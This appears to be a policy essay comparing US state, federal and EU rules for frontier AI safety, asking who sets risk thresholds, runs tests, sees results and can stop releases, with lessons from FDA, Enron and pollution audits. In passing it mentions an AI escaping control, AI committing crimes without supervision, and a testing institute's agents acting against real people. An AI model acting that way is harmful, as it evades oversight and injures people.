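American states have mostly asked for transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that make companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a rewrite removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

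Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares all three laws and finds that only Illinois requires outside audits, which will be annual and start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners had wanted audits in the other two states as well, and that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge or override some state AI laws.

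The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in any of the three states.

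The federal government relies on agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The British institute also needs the companies' consent. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a broader review system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework, designed by a group under the National Security Agency, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. According to BGR Group (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Participation is voluntary, and the government kept the framework confidential. In September campaign groups asked the president to publish it (Americans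 for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers at length: each company should monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

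In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls in place. The wording is weaker for the board committee's first review, which the companies "will aim to" hold by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

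### Who decides what

| | Names the risks | Sets the thresholds | Runs the tests | Sees the raw results | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval, for comparison | Law and FDA | FDA, on measures fixed before the trial | Company | FDA | FDA, before sale |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Code names four, company looks for others | Company, and the Commission can object | Company, usually with outside evaluators | Company, and the Commission on request | Commission, mainly after release |
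| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Law | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Company | Company, and from 2028 an auditor checks compliance | Company, and its auditor in part | Company |
| UK and US institutes' agreements | Institute | Company | Institute and company, separately | Each sees its own | Company |
| US federal review, June 2026 | Government | Not public | Government and company, separately | Each sees its own | Company on paper, sometimes the government in practice |
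| White House accord | Accord | Company | Company, and an auditor checks its controls | Company, and its auditor in part | Company |

The FDA leaves most testing to the manufacturer, but it sets the thresholds, sees the raw data and can refuse approval. California and New York leave these powers to AI companies.

The testing institutes and the state governments each have a power the other lacks. Britain's institute can run its own tests but can't compel anyone to act on the results, while California can fine a company but doesn't test models. A regulator with both powers could check a company's claims and penalize false ones.

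Even when legislators name the risks themselves, their list may be influenced by the companies, since GovAI found that company frameworks were a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. The three state laws use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI commits without supervision, and an AI escaping control, but only if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or the damage could exceed $1 billion. It doesn't cover discrimination or small-scale fraud. The EU's code adds harmful manipulation.

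In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although American developers can, on paper, release whatever they like. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system as formalising what the administration already does. The government may therefore have more power than its published rules suggest, though outsiders can't tell what standard it applies.

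### One risk, from the company to the state's file

If a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has trained a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, SB 53 relies on the company's judgement at almost every step.

1. The company works out whether the law covers the model. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and only the company has the training records. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that figure.
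2. The company judges whether the danger fits the legal definition, which requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to a catastrophe. Engineers and lawyers could reasonably disagree about what is foreseeable.
3. The company writes the threshold. The law makes it publish a framework that explains how it sets and applies thresholds, but the law doesn't contain one for biological weapons.
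4. The company designs the test and interprets the result. Say that 20 novices try a harmless stand-in for the task with the model's help, and 20 try it without. Eight of the first group succeed, compared with four of the second.
5. The company chooses the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Its framework has to cover this decision, but nobody outside has to approve it.
6. The company summarises its assessment in a public report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the report must include the results and the role of any outside evaluators, and that a company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

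The fourth step leaves the most room for interpretation. Novices who used the model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 20% for those without it. But if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time, so the company could truthfully report that it found "no statistically significant improvement". If it had chosen to test 100 people in each group, the same success rates would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith, but it sets no minimum number of participants for a test.

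If the company releases the model, California's Office of Emergency Services can read the published framework and report, as anyone can. For models used in-house, the California bill also requires the company to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The company keeps the volunteers' transcripts. A state official who read "no statistically significant improvement" could not tell that the success rate had doubled unless the company included the figures.

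The state learns more if something goes badly wrong. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, and the state can pass the report to the legislature or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But a worrying test result about biological weapons isn't such an incident. The law's best check on the fourth step may be its protection for whistleblowers, which the California Legislature (2025) lists among the main provisions. An employee who thought the company had deliberately made the test too small could tell the Attorney General.

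The EU's regulator would get much more. A company that signed the code has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test was like but would seldom reveal a rare problem. If one answer in 100 were dangerous, five samples would include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. The office can ask for more, and the Act also lets the Commission demand documents and test the model itself. How much the Commission relies on the company will therefore depend partly on how often it uses these powers.

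### The case for relying on companies

Legislators have good reason to leave so much to the companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The British institute's expert-level cyber tasks went from impossible for any model to mostly solved in about a year. A law that used those tasks as a sign of extreme danger would have needed rewriting within a year.

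The 10²⁶ figure seems to be going out of date in the same way, if Kaplan is right about Anthropic's models. This is a fair argument against putting any technical threshold in a statute. But an agency could set the threshold and revise it every few months, so the argument doesn't show that the company should set it.

Agencies would need people who understand the models, and such people are scarce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 partly by arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise. Its list of contributors shows how small the field is. One of the writers now works for the California agency that receives the companies' reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 and now works for Anthropic. An adviser to the report has joined OpenAI.

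*Trust but Verify* also describes a dilemma for legislatures, which may lock in a bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It is better than Robert Kehoe's rule on leaded petrol, which let companies carry on until somebody else proved harm, because AI companies now have to document the risks while they sell their products. But this advantage depends on the government checking the documents, and *Trust but Verify* says that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

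### The case against

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute sent the US Senate a letter asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but the structure of the state laws gives them a good argument.

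Under SB 53, a company can break the law by failing to follow its own framework. This improves on voluntary policies by making promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to testing every new model on 200 volunteers, while another commits to "appropriate testing". If both use only 100 volunteers, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, because critics can point out vague promises and customers can avoid the companies that make them.

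Outside audits only partly help. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework can give a clean report even if the framework is weak. Regulators made a similar mistake over bisphenol A when they treated good laboratory records as evidence that a test was sensitive.

Auditors also depend on their clients for income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, despite having experienced staff, professional standards and a reputation to protect, and Enron collapsed in 2001. AI auditors have fewer established standards to rely on when a client objects to a finding.

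Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle a conflict of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. It could also agree to leave the main risks out of its review, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole model. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the objection is correct, because the accord as written would let a company meet the December deadline by hiring almost anyone.

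### Public testers and better auditors

Governments could hire more testers of their own, which would put a public body in the "runs the tests" and "sees the raw results" columns for every American row. Britain's institute costs little compared with developing a leading model. Staff would be harder to find than money, because the companies pay so well, and a public laboratory would need tight security to hold unreleased models. The testers would also need a legal right of access, because without one a company could withdraw its cooperation after an unwelcome result.

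Public testers make mistakes too, as the British institute did when its agents acted against real people and organisations. But public testers have the advantage that they don't sell the model or depend on its maker for future contracts.

A cheaper change would be to require companies to keep all their test records and hand them over on request. The regulator would then see the raw results without needing its own laboratory. In the example of the 40 novices, an official could see that the success rate had doubled and ask for a bigger test. The company already has the records, so most of the cost would be protecting them. Files on biological weapons tests would be very useful to a criminal who stole them, so officials might sometimes have to read them at the company's offices.

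Changing how auditors are paid would make the auditors already in the table more credible, though it wouldn't add anyone new. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for this. Factories there had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly selected some factories for a new system that assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

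The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the central fund and how much to the repeated measurements. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a study of whether a model helps novices. Still, governments could copy most of the system for AI. A levy of 0.2% on a company with £33 billion in annual revenue would raise £66 million, enough to pay for the whole British institute. The company would lose the power to choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. But companies could bargain over how the money is spent each time the levy comes up for renewal, as happens with the FDA's fees.

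Auditor rules would be the easiest remedy to add to the White House accord. They could bar an audit firm from judging controls it had designed, make it disclose its other business with the client, and require every report to state what the auditor left out. Illinois already requires competence, publication and screening for conflicts of interest. Its law accepts compliance with a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

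Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors, at least at first. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. The state laws partly avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would change the American rows more. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

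The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would change the least. It would have independent organisations verify the models and would let the government stop a release, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep much of their influence over the thresholds. An official who wanted to block a model would also have to explain what it had failed, which is harder without a standard.

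Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the closest of the three to drug approval, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It would also rely on independent organisations for testing, so the rules on who may test and who pays them would matter a great deal. If a review took 60 days and a company released a model every two months, it would always have a model under review. The delay could hold back useful features and fixes as well as dangers, and officials might face pressure to approve models quickly, as they have with drugs.

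The SAFE AI Act would take the most from the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it in November. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government would set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Under the bill, the government would join or replace the company in the last four columns of the table.

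If the evaluators were placed inside companies, they could examine models used only in-house, which tests of public models can't cover. Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what the company tells them about these models. The evaluators would also see how staff reached their conclusions, including the tests that never appear in a system card.

But the evaluators might come to think like their hosts. Bank regulators have tried a similar arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found that supervisors who worked inside the banks had often become too deferential to them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but each would have to spend months learning a new company's systems. Alternatively, a second team outside the company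 could repeat some of the tests. Both options require more experts, and governments already find them hard to hire.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Liability doesn't require officials to predict which test will reveal a danger, and it gives a company a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of. Liability would work badly for a catastrophe, as would Grossman's guarantees.

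Companies are offering Congress alternative bills. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Legislators can compare such a draft with the other bills by checking who would hold each of the five powers, which requires neither technical knowledge nor a view on whether Anthropic is sincere.

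Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. For more than a year, the government could therefore stop a release without having evaluators inside the companies. Unless CAISI had already tested the model, the secretary would have to rely largely on evidence from the company that built it.
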